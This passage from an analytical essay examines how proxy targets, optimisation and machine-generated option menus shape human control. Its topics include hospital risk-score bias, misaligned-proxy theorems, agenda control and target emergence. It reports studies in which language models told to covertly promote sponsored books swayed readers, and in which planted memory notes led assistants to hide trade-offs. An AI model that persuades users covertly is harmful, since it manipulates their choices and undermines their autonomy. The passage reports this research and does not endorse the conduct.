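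Doctors could have corrected the ranking, since they saw more of each patient's record than just the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if patients had been drawn at random from those with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with undoing a small part of the bias, but the difference was not statistically significant in their own test (p = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent. The doctors made the final choice, but they mostly followed a ranking determined by the target variable.

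Cost was a defensible target. The programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But avoidable cost would have been a better target, even for saving money, because these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies and they increase spending on routine care.

Illness is an imperfect target too. The hospital wanted to help the patients who would benefit most, and assumed these were the ones with the greatest needs. A count of conditions can give a mild illness as much weight as a severe one, and it misses undiagnosed illnesses. The 26.7 per cent share of Black patients therefore follows from a more defensible target, but it is not the correct share.

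When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new target that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The researchers and the company then began working together on a better version for general use.

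### What American rules ask of such tools

Hospitals later gained a way to learn more about the scores they buy. From January 2025, certified patient-record software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about that tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built the tool, who paid for it, its intended use, the data used to train it and how the developer validated it. A hospital might have learned from the validation details whether the developer had tested a score against illness or spending.

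That requirement is about to end. On 26 October 2026, ONC, the federal office that certifies the software, released a final rule, HTI-5. The rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists the disclosures, often called model cards, among the requirements it eliminates. Most provisions take effect 60 days after the rule's publication on 28 October, and the rest on 1 January 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

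When ONC proposed the change, it argued that nobody had shown that the disclosures were clinically useful, as the law firm Reed Smith explains in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. A nurse in the middle of a shift may indeed get little from a list of 31 facts, but a purchasing committee or an outside researcher could get more.

A separate federal rule forbids hospitals and insurers from discriminating by characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability when they use decision tools for patient care. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics, according to the text in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*. The score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used age and sex, so this duty would have covered it, but race was not an input.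 Because the duty depends on a tool's inputs rather than on what it predicts, a hospital would have to discover bias from a cost target some other way. That bias might still violate the general ban.

The hospital would also bear the liability. McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools* notes that the Department of Health and Human Services declined to make developers share it. Hospitals had to comply by May 2025, but by then changing policy priorities and a major reorganisation had made it unclear how far the department meant to enforce the rule, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*. In June 2026, the department announced that it would not enforce some gender identity provisions of the wider regulation because a court had struck them down, according to LeadingAge's *HHS no longer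 enforcing prohibition against gender identity discrimination*. The part on decision tools therefore appears to stand.

### When an omitted objective shares the same budget

The hospital's software only ranked patients, and its ranking was wrong because cost reflected need differently in two groups. A search algorithm can do a different kind of damage because it changes the plan itself to raise the proxy as far as possible. Economists have long studied a similar problem in workplaces, where an employer rewards what it can measure and the staff pursue that instead of what the employer wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates this work to the problem of specifying goals for AI.

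Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when leaving something out of a proxy inevitably leads to a bad outcome. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a machine a proxy that covers only J < L of them. The person's true value, U(s), rises with every attribute of the state s. The attributes share a limited resource, such as money or attention, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i can't fall below a floor, bᵢ. The machine keeps changing the world to raise the proxy, regardless of the effect on U.

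Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of these four attributes. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four can add up to no more than 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers tell the machine to maximise revenue and engagement quality. The table adds a plausible starting point and a floor of zero for each attribute.

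| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true value rises at first and then falls below its starting level. Designers who watched only the proxy would have no reason to stop at 20.

The first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If an omitted attribute were above its floor, the machine could score higher by moving a little of the resource from that attribute to one in the proxy, so it would not have settled.

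The second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm. It concerns the set of possible states whose true value is at least u, where u can be any level, however low. The set is *compact*, which here means that it includes its edges and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction, only under certain conditions. If it is compact for every u, then optimising any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it covers will eventually push true value down to u or lower, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The converse also holds, so without compactness there is no such guarantee. Loosely, compactness means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can have this effect, because each extra unit of revenue adds less value for the resources it uses, until it is no longer worth the diversity the site gives up.

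The condition fails in some simple cases. If two attributes are equally valuable and trade one for one within a budget of 10, the total stays at 10 even when the machine moves everything from one to the other. A high floor also limits the harm, as with the website, where the loss stopped at 14.14. A law or contract that guarantees a minimum level of service sets such a floor.

People can also prevent the harm by making the machine leave every attribute the proxy omits unchanged. If the proxy is suitably chosen, any gain in it is then a gain in true value. However, the machine would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

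Alternatively, people can keep changing the proxy to cover the J attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true value then rises, but only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people update its instructions. On the website, revenue and engagement add the most at the start. By the middle row of the table, all four attributes add the same amount, and the designers should stop the machine. If the machine might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

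These results assume one person with fixed wishes, and they don't establish how soon the harm occurs. A city that runs a search for an afternoon may stop while true value is still rising. But the results do show that a better optimiser isn't necessarily an improvement when the proxy is incomplete.

A proxy can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a machine that can receive a large reward, M, for reaching a goal, but must then spend a very long time in a state that gives little reward. If the proxy also gives the machine M/20 for every moment it spends in an intermediate state on the way to the goal, the machine gets a higher average reward by staying there and never reaching the goal. The ambulance service's mistake of scoring response time as well as safety is similar but less extreme.

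### Whether an explicit proxy is at least easier to fix

Nobody can measure health or community well-being directly, so a hospital that refused to use proxies would have to rely on doctors' impressions, which are also stand-ins. A doctor who judges need by how often a patient comes in makes much the same mistake as the cost model, but the doctor's mistake is harder to correct because nobody can rerun ten years of that doctor's decisions with a different definition of need. By contrast, the manufacturer of the hospital score removed most of the measured bias by changing only the target.

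People can audit a proxy only if they can see it and have some other measure of the objective. Obermeyer and colleagues had both, which they stress is rare because companies usually keep such algorithms private. A researcher checking a model trained on arrests may have no better record of crime to compare it with. Auditors also need a reason to look, and the hospital's software was working well by the industry's usual test, which is how accurately it predicts cost.

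CarCorp's final target was explicit, but an auditor who saw only the finished model would have checked whether it could pick out scores above 500. According to an earlier report that Barocas co-wrote, and that Passi and Barocas quote, teams make many such decisions early and quickly and rarely revisit them. A simple precaution would be to write the objective next to the target variable and note who made each substitution and why, which would have taken about five lines at CarCorp.

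An audit can show that a proxy is bad without settling what should replace it. The hospital would still have to choose between predicting avoidable cost, which would make the top group 21 per cent Black, and predicting illness, which would make it 26.7 per cent Black. The choice depends on whether the programme is meant to prevent emergencies or to look after the sickest patients, and the hospital can't decide that by collecting more patient data.

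## What choosing among machine-generated options controls

A common reassurance about AI decision support is that a human has the final say. As an argument, it runs:

1. Whoever makes the final choice controls the decision.
2. A human makes the final choice.
3. So a human controls the decision.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. There is some doubt about the first, because the doctors who used the hospital's risk score made the final choice but mostly followed its ranking.

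To test the first premise, we can reasonably say that people control a decision to the extent that they get what they want from it and would still get what they wanted if they wanted something else. For example, a passenger who likes a bus's route doesn't control it, because the bus would follow the same route if the passenger wanted to go elsewhere.

### How a search finds efficient options

Pareto-efficient options are those that no other option *dominates* by being at least as good on every stated objective and better on at least one. Showing a committee only these options looks harmless, since nobody seems to have a reason to choose a timetable that costs more and gives slower journeys than another. Analysts also don't have to weight the objectives in advance, because the committee can look at the trade-offs and decide.

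Most real problems have too many possible plans to check one by one. Analysts often use a *multi-objective evolutionary algorithm*, which works roughly like this:

1. It creates a batch of plans at random, each one a list of numbers such as departure times.
2. It simulates each plan and records a score on every stated objective.
3. It compares the plans and stores the ones that nothing dominates in an archive.
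4. It makes new plans by combining parts of two good ones and changing a few numbers at random.
5. It scores the new plans, updates the archive, and goes back to step 4 until it reaches its stopping rule.

The archive is only an approximation, because nobody knows what the search missed. Some versions of the algorithm also need a person to specify the smallest difference in each objective that matters. They then treat plans that differ by less as equivalent and keep one of them.

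Suppose a city has to replace the water main under a shopping street, and the search has found three plans.

| Plan | Cost (£ million) | Delay (minutes per journey) | Disruption (shops closed) | Efficient on cost and delay? | Efficient on all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 14 | 7 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 12 | 12 | 5 | No | Yes |

If the engineers stated only cost and delay, plan A dominates plan C, and the algorithm discards C. The committee then chooses between A and B, so at least 60 shops close. A member who cares only about the shops will pick B and may be satisfied with the result. Plan C would have closed only five shops, but it would have cost £2 million more than plan A and made each journey two minutes longer.

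The committee can't bring C back by changing the weights, because A has the better total for any positive weights on cost and delay. A longer search won't bring C back either.

The city could fix this by making disruption an objective, and it should if anybody thinks of it. But it can't include everything that might matter, because each extra objective makes more plans efficient. If 1,000 plans had unrelated scores across objectives, about 7 of them would be efficient on two objectives, 29 on three and 157 on five. Somebody would then have to shorten the list before the committee saw it.

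### Searching among the rejected plans

The American engineer Downey Brill described this problem in 1979. *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* criticises planners for using optimization models to find "the answer". Because the models leave out important parts of the planning problem, the best plan may be one that the analysis rejects as inferior.

Brill and two colleagues, Chang and Hopkins, developed a remedy in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982). They observed that a model often has many solutions that score nearly the same on the stated objectives but are drastically different as plans. Some of these may be much better on matters that the model omits, so the computer should look for them deliberately. Their method, known as hop, skip and jump, first finds a good plan in the usual way. The analyst then decides how much worse than this plan another may be,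 and the computer solves a new problem:

minimise Σ xₖ over all k in K, subject to fⱼ(x) ≤ Tⱼ for every objective j.

Here xₖ is the amount of ingredient k in a plan, such as metres of trench in a particular street, and K is the set of ingredients that earlier plans used. Each fⱼ(x) is the plan's result on a stated objective, such as cost, and Tⱼ is the worst result the analyst will tolerate. The computer therefore looks for an acceptable plan that shares as little as possible with the earlier ones. The analyst then adds the new plan's ingredients to K and repeats the process.

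In the water-main example, suppose plan A digs up the shopping street and plan C goes round by the canal. If the analyst allows 20 per cent more cost and delay than plan A, the limit for each is 12, and plan C just qualifies. If the analyst allows only 10 per cent more, the committee doesn't see plan C. The method also looks for different plans, but they may not be less disruptive. It might return one that runs through a school playground. That plan could still be useful, because the committee would see the problem at once and could add an objective.

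Energy planners use the approach because they have to make decisions about whole national systems. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University describe two pathways to net-zero emissions at close to the lowest cost. One has lower emissions from electricity and relies more on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The other uses more electricity and more carbon capture and storage. The two pathways represent groups in a much larger set of results, and the researchers caution that the choice of representatives can be biased unless the search has explored the alternatives thoroughly. The university whose stakeholders had 691 energy options had the same difficulty choosing which to show.

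### Four ways to protect Hanoi

A listed objective can also fail because of the formula that expresses it. In *Rival framings*, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) studied this on Vietnam's Red River, where the four largest reservoirs supply electricity, irrigate farms and protect Hanoi, whose dikes are 13.4 metres high, from floods. A full reservoir generates more electricity because the water falls farther, but a reservoir needs spare room to catch a flood.

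The researchers compared four formulations of the problem, using an evolutionary algorithm to search for efficient operating policies under each one. A policy is a formula with 176 adjustable numbers that uses the amount of water in storage, the inflow and the date to set each day's release. In the table, a 100-year flood is a level that the river has a 1 per cent chance of reaching in any year.

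| Formulation | Objectives for power and water supply | Objectives for floods | What its policies did to flood risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Good results in the worst of 50 simulated 20-year periods | Low average damage in the worst of those periods | Several failed to protect Hanoi from a 100-year flood |
| Worst first percentile | Good results in about the worst year in 100 | A low peak in a 100-year flood, and a quick return to normal levels | Protected Hanoi from a 100-year flood, including in new simulations |
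| Expected value | Good results in an average year | The same peak objective, and a quick return on average | Peaks were higher in new simulations than in the original ones |
| Expected value with steady power | The same, plus little variation in power from year to year | The same as for expected value | Peaks were also higher in new simulations, but by less |

The last three formulations also required the peak of a 100-year flood to stay below the top of the dikes.

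The worst-case formulation was supposed to be very cautious about floods. The ministry responsible wanted conservative policies, and a Vietnamese flood committee had suggested the damage formula, in which damage rises steeply once the river passes 11.25 metres. But the formula averaged damage over 20 years. With invented numbers, a policy that causes damage of 5 every year gets the same score as one that causes damage of 100 in a single year and none in the other 19. The policies found with this formulation kept the reservoirs fuller than those found with any other, which was good for generating electricity. When a big flood came, the largest reservoirs filled up and had to spill water towards Hanoi while smaller ones still had room.

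Quinn and colleagues then picked three policies from the worst-case set: the best for power, the best for floods and a compromise. The river at Hanoi behaved much the same under all three. An official who feared floods and one who wanted electricity could have picked different policies from this set and got almost the same flood risk, so neither had much control over it. Choosing among the policies from the worst-first-percentile formulation did make a clear difference.

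But that formulation's policies produce less electricity in an average year, and its best flood policy lets the river exceed the first alarm level of 6 metres more often so that it exceeds 11.25 metres less often. People still have to decide whether that is worth it. The study is a simulation that assumes future rainfall will resemble the past, and all four formulations treat the height of the dikes as fixed.

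The researchers found the fault by scoring every policy on the other formulations' objectives, using 100 times as many simulations as in the search. A committee could ask for this check on any set of options. Consultation alone would probably not have revealed the fault, because local officials had already helped set the alarm levels and the damage formula.

### One offer, take it or leave it

Nobody on the Red River was trying to limit what officials could choose, but other proposers do have a stake in the outcome. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much power people gain from being the only ones who can make a proposal. One of their examples was school budgets in the United States, where officials propose a figure, voters accept or reject it, and a legal rule sets what the schools get if voters reject it.

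In a hypothetical version with one selector, the selector's ideal budget is 50, the proposer's is 100, and the budget stays at 10 if the selector says no. The selector cares only about how far the budget is from 50, in either direction. Because the status quo is 40 below the ideal, the selector will accept anything up to 90, which is 40 above it. The proposer offers 90, or slightly less to avoid a tie, and the selector accepts, ending up about as far from 50 as before.

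For a selector with ideal v and a status quo q below it, the highest acceptable offer is 2v − q.

| Status quo | Highest offer the selector accepts | Distance from the selector's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 10 | 90 | 40 |
| 40 | 60 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |

The proposer therefore gains most when the status quo is worst. (The exact limits depend on the symmetric preferences. If the selector minded overspending twice as much as underspending, the limit with a status quo of 10 would be 70.) Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one, although in a standard cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition. They also warn that making government agencies justify their budgets from zero, a reform intended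 to cut waste, could have the opposite effect for essential services.

Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test in Oregon, where a school district's fallback budget depended on its spending in 1916, increased by 6 per cent a year. If the theory is right, districts that happened to spend little in 1916 should spend more today, other things being equal. Their 1978 paper doesn't report results of the test. The same reasoning suggests that a student with an essay due at midnight will accept a worse draft from a chatbot than a student with a week to spare would.

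A selector's control depends on how close the nearest option is to what they want, and very little on how many options there are. If they want 50, a menu of 50 and 90 restores their control because they can choose 50. A menu of 80, 85 and 90 is longer but barely helps, because the closest option is 80.

So the first premise is false as stated. Someone who can only accept or refuse can reject anything worse than the status quo. That protection can be valuable, but it is much less than control.

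The selector still influences the offer, since a selector whose ideal was 45 would accept nothing above 80. This influence grows if the proposer doesn't know what the selector will refuse. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, analyse this case when the proposer can offer a menu. Under some conditions, the proposer does best by offering everything between the status quo and their own ideal. In the example, that is every budget from 10 to 100, and the selector picks 50. Under other conditions, the menu might start at 70, and the selector picks 70.

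Kartik and colleagues also find that, when the best menu is a range of this kind, the proposer offers a narrower range to a selector who is more likely to share the proposer's aims, because that selector is less likely to refuse. If companies learn how often each customer rejects a suggestion, the customers who refuse least often could end up with the narrowest range of options, though this is speculation.

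Rejecting an offer and asking for another may or may not help. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) models repeated offers and finds that the proposer loses most of their advantage in some outcomes, but in others does as well as if they could commit to future offers in advance.

People who use a chatbot are less restricted to the options they are offered than voters in a referendum, because they can type in their own or try a different chatbot. This is a good reason not to apply the setter model to every use of AI. But these remedies help only with options that people can think of, and the family who wanted a cheaper holiday never thought of the Saturday shift. A committee whose city has paid for one software package may also have no other system to ask.

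### When a group votes on one option after another

Groups have another weakness, because the order in which they vote can decide the result. Suppose three councillors must choose what to build on an empty site. The options include a library and the same library at twice the price.

| Councillor | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Clinic | Library | Overpriced library | Pool |
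| Ben | Library | Overpriced library | Pool | Clinic |
| Carla | Pool | Clinic | Library | Overpriced library |

The library is the current plan. The chair proposes the clinic instead, and Ana and Carla vote for it. The chair then proposes the pool, which beats the clinic with votes from Ben and Carla. Finally the chair proposes the same library at twice the price, which beats the pool with votes from Ana and Ben. The chair closes the meeting with the more expensive library as the plan, although all three councillors preferred the original.

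In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), the American political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that this can happen very generally when options differ in at least two respects, such as cost and location. Such options almost never include one that beats all the others by majority vote. When none does, a chain of options connects almost any two, and a majority prefers each option in the chain to the one before. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore lead the group almost anywhere, even to an option that is worse for everyone. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that, in some circumstances, controlling only the agenda seems to be enough to control a group's decision.

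*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) sets out the strong assumptions the theorem needs. The agenda setter has to know everybody's preferences. Members have to vote for a new proposal even if they like it only slightly better, and they have to vote for whichever of the two they prefer, without considering later votes. If the councillors had seen all three votes listed in advance, Carla would have foreseen that the pool would lose the next vote, and she would have voted for the clinic over the pool. The council would then have built the clinic.

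The setter also has to be able to introduce the status quo at the start. British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts it in the last vote, where the original library would have beaten the overpriced one by three votes to none.

Finally, the setter may need many proposals. Feld and colleagues assume that each member prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal, and they measure disagreement with the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the members' ideals on either side. If the yolk has radius r and the status quo is a distance d from its centre, the outcome after k votes can be at most d + 2kr from the centre. If r is 1 and d is 2, the setter needs at least nine votes to reach a point 20 from the centre, and the proposals have to swing widely from one side to the other. But the setter can reach any point closer to the centre than the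 status quo in one or two votes. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small in most groups, which would make extreme results hard to engineer.

A committee that compares forty timetables side by side is in a different position, since nobody is leading it through a series of paired votes. Software could make the trick easier where paired votes do happen, because it can produce any number of intermediate proposals and might predict how members will vote on them. But members can protect themselves with the old rules of publishing the agenda in advance and including the status quo in the final vote.

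### What people do with options that AI writes

Recent experiments have studied how people choose when a language model supplies or presents the options. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 307 moral dilemmas with two options each. To each they added a compromise and a *reframed* option, which changes the conflict itself, for example by bringing in somebody the dilemma had left out. Graduate students and graduates wrote the additions for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the rest. Five people then judged each dilemma, and the researchers counted the majority's choice.

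People chose one of the added options in 60.4 per cent of the dilemmas with human-written additions and 62.2 per cent of those with GPT-5's. None of these choices was available on the original menu. These percentages overstate the effect, because two of the four options were new and people choosing at random would have picked a new one half the time. The compromises were popular, chosen 35 to 38 per cent of the time compared with 25 per cent expected by chance, but the reframed options did no better than chance.

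Language models were less even-handed. Fifteen models chose the added options in an average of 41 per cent of the dilemmas when people had written those options, and 82 per cent when GPT-5 had. The two groups contained different dilemmas, so Choi and colleagues don't claim that authorship caused the gap. It is still a reason for caution about having one model write the options and another shorten the list. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, argues that if many people use the same model both to suggest ideas and to rank them, their choices become correlated.

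An assistant can steer people even when they can choose from a large catalogue. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent readers to pick an e-book to receive after the study. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five language models. In the table, detection is the average share of the books participants named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

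| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

About 20 per cent of people would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. Putting the sponsored books first made little difference, so in this case the order gave the proposer hardly any power. Persuasion made a large difference. For roughly 40 in every 100 people who talked to the persuasive model, the random draw seems to have determined whether they took a sponsored book. The labels reduced the effect of persuasion only slightly, and the reduction wasn't statistically significant.

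It is less clear that the persuasion harmed anyone. When Salvi and colleagues offered people a dollar in exchange for the book, between 30 and 39 per cent in each condition kept it, and the differences between conditions were not significant. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions. The readers may have found a book they liked just as much. But a wrong choice of book does very little harm, and people might resist persuasion better when choosing a mortgage.

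The number of options can also affect which ones people choose. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that evaluators who have too many ideas to read use rules of thumb that count against novel ones. People may avoid novelty even without that pressure. The review of collective creativity reports that users of Artbreeder, a website where people alter one another's images, preferred to work on simpler and less novel images, although the more novel ones led to more popular results.

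Better sorting may reduce reviewers' workload. In data from 153 contests with over 74,000 submissions, Kireyev and colleagues found that a model combining ratings from experts and a language model could have let reviewers find every finalist while reading 28.4 per cent fewer entries. Most of the gain came from giving more weight to experts whose past ratings matched the sponsors' preferences. As a result, ideas that sponsors wouldn't usually like may be read later.

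### Whether a human makes the final choice

A person usually makes the formal choice by clicking "accept", signing a form or voting, but a single click can approve many of the tool's choices at once. According to *Think Before You Accept* (2026), most commercial AI writing tools let people accept a whole batch of suggestions by default.

People also hand over choices in conversations with AI assistants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world use, describes users who asked for complete scripts or step-by-step plans about work, money or relationships and appeared to accept them with little thought of their own. The researchers singled these out as severe cases, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

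Sometimes the assistant stops offering a choice without anyone asking it to. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested responses to 20 questions whose answers depended on the user's values. When the assistant's stored notes about the user were neutral, at most 3 per cent of responses told the user what to do without explaining the trade-off. Such responses appeared when the notes said the user liked brief replies, and the effect was strongest when the notes contained a preference the researchers had planted. Users would find this hard to notice because the response doesn't show the notes that caused it.

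If an AI agent makes the choice outright, the second premise is false. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared people's own choices (of films, for example) with those agents made for them, and found the agents' choices more typical and less diverse.

Giving up the final choice may matter less if a person still controls what comes before it. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* describes experiments in which people and AI systems took turns improving a piece of code. The AI systems were poor judges that gave inflated scores and preferred their own work. Even so, replacing the human selector with an AI did not make the results worse, as long as a human still wrote the instructions. Coding is a favourable case because people largely agree on what a working program is. Members of a council choosing between shops and journey times have no such agreement, so they would have good reason to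 want control of both the instructions and the vote.

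## Objectives that form while people work with AI

People have to know what they want before they can write good instructions for a machine. Decision analysts often assume that people already have objectives and need only recall them, though they may forget some. On another view, people partly form their objectives while they decide. An observer can't easily tell which is happening, and Bond's studies of forgotten objectives couldn't distinguish between the two.

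A good enough questionnaire could collect a committee's objectives if the committee already had them, and a machine could then do much of the remaining work. But if the committee forms some of its objectives by looking at options, whoever supplies those options also influences the objectives.

### Preferences that depend on the question

The American psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed the evidence for the second view in a 1995 article, *The Construction of Preference*. Some of it came from gambling experiments that he ran with Sarah Lichtenstein. In an invented example, one bet offers an 80 per cent chance of winning £10 and another offers a 10 per cent chance of winning £80, so each pays £8 on average. Many people choose the likely win when offered bets like these, but put a higher price on the long shot when asked what they would sell each bet for. This is called a *preference reversal*.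 Someone who prices the likely win at £7 and the long shot at £9, yet prefers the likely win, would swap a bet they priced at £9 for one they priced at £7. A common explanation is that people focus more on the size of the prize when setting a price and more on the odds when choosing.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews many similar findings. People like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear the equivalent figure for how many die. The order of questions in a survey changes the answers. Choosing an option often makes people value it more and the rejected one less, mostly when they had no strong preference to begin with.

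The *compromise effect* occurs when adding an extreme option makes another option more attractive because it now looks moderate. A committee might be evenly split between a £10 million water main and a better one for £14 million. If a lavish £25 million plan is added, the £14 million plan may become the favourite. An additive value function with fixed weights can't produce this shift, because each plan's total depends only on its own scores. AI can easily generate lavish plans, so it could change a committee's choice by adding options that nobody picks.

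We have no independent way to check whether a gambler's choice or price shows what they really prefer, so we can't test the claim that people have fixed preferences and only report them badly. The evidence also doesn't show that people make up all their preferences as they go. Someone with a nut allergy knows what to avoid before seeing a menu, and Kanwal and Tran distinguish passing wants from broad values, which can persist for decades. People probably bring fairly firm general wishes to a decision and work out many of the exact trade-offs when asked.

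People may also lack the knowledge to have a preference. A first-time hiker who doesn't know what tread does can't say how deep a boot's tread should be. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, such as its neckline and material. Participants could state a preference straight away, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered every question unaided. Participants stated a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 per cent after getting an explanation.

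The team then built a shopping test with simulated customers who start out knowing only some of their preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 per cent of the time when it had all the preferences at the start, but the model and customer together found it only 27.6 per cent of the time after five rounds of conversation. In conversation, none of the five models tested, all since overtaken, exceeded 56 per cent in any of the three product areas. Each simulated customer had one correct item from the beginning, so the conversation could only uncover existing preferences, and the test can't show whether an assistant helps people form new ones.

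### When the standard of success comes late

Many people expect human involvement in skilled work to shrink as AI improves. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*, argue that in some tasks it will persist. They accept that people now take part partly to make up for the machines' weaknesses, which may disappear, and partly because they learn from the work or have to answer for it. Their main argument concerns *target emergence*. A target, in their sense, is whatever determines what counts as success at a given moment. The argument runs roughly as follows:

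1. In some tasks, nobody has a settled target at the start.
2. The target that comes to apply rests on the person's own evaluation.
3. That evaluation takes shape as the person responds to drafts, comparisons and alternatives.
4. So even a very capable system can't replace that person.

In an example from Fourati and colleagues, someone asks an image generator for a modern coffee shop. Asking for a brighter picture changes only the picture, and asking for rough versions first changes only the procedure. But after seeing several images, the person realises that they want a warm, quiet neighbourhood café, which changes the target. Fourati and colleagues write the process as Gₜ₊₁ = Φ(Hₜ), where Gₜ₊₁ is the next target, Hₜ is the history of the interaction so far, and Φ is whatever process turns that history into a target. If the target were fixed, every G would be the same. They place no restrictions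 on Φ, so the formula is a precise statement of their claim but not evidence for it.

The first premise covers three kinds of case, some stronger than others. A target is *revealed* when a researcher who knows what is new about a paper puts it into words. The family who asked for a cheaper holiday also had a target to reveal, because they already minded how little they saw each other. A target is *refined* when the vague aim of writing a persuasive paper becomes clarity, rigour and accessibility. It is *constituted* when the standard changes, as when a designer who wanted a minimalist look explores alternatives and decides that accessibility matters more. Only constituted targets clearly conflict with the view that people report objectives they already have, and they are the hardest to demonstrate.

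Some apparent changes of target are not real changes. Fourati and colleagues describe a person who starts by caring equally about quality and cost, sees that cost hardly varies among the options, and then puts more weight on quality. This adjustment is recommended in swing weighting, and the person may still care about each pound as much as before.

The second premise is convincing in the café example, because only the person can say whether the picture is what they want. It is weaker where success depends on other people. A hospital manager might spend weeks working with an assistant and develop a subtle new idea of a well-run waiting list, while the patients' joints get worse. Fourati and colleagues extend their argument to groups that negotiate a shared target, but in the hospital that would be a reason to involve the patients, and the manager's participation would not substitute for theirs.

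The argument doesn't apply to tasks with a fixed target, such as converting units, transcribing speech or formatting references, and Fourati and colleagues are happy to automate these. Many projects contain both kinds of work, so a designer might explore freely at first and hand over the routine parts once the priorities are stable. A rough way to check whether priorities are stable is to write a marking scheme before seeing any options, then ask after seeing some whether it still seems right. If it does, people can safely leave more of the work to a machine.

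### Predicting where somebody will end up

Fourati and colleagues argue that the customer might reject the neighbourhood café if a system predicted they would come to want it and drew it at once. The customer wouldn't yet have made the comparisons that would have made it appealing. The system could add a persuasive explanation; in that case, they say, the longer conversation has been "compressed into a single persuasive exchange".

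With this reply, the conclusion still holds but is much less reassuring, because the person's part in forming the target could shrink to reading one message and agreeing with it. That is close to being given a take-it-or-leave-it offer and persuaded to accept it. So the argument gives good reason to think that the person must come to endorse the target, but much weaker reason to expect them to do much to form it.

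Fourati and colleagues also doubt that anyone could predict so well. In their simple model, the target is either 0 or 1 and has a 5 per cent chance of switching in each round, for reasons nobody can observe in advance. Even a system that knows these odds has only about a 0.6 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of predicting 100 rounds in a row correctly.

But the objection only requires the system to predict the final target. In the same model, the chance that the target ends where it began is (1 + 0.9ⁿ)/2 after n rounds. That is 67 per cent after ten rounds and almost 50 per cent after 100, which is no better than chance. This result assumes that the chance of a switch stays the same in every round. If it starts at 5 per cent and halves each round, the final target matches the first about 91 per cent of the time, even after many rounds. Prediction may therefore work well for people whose goals settle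 quickly, but it fails for people who never settle, because they have no final target to predict.

### A conversation that shifted people's values

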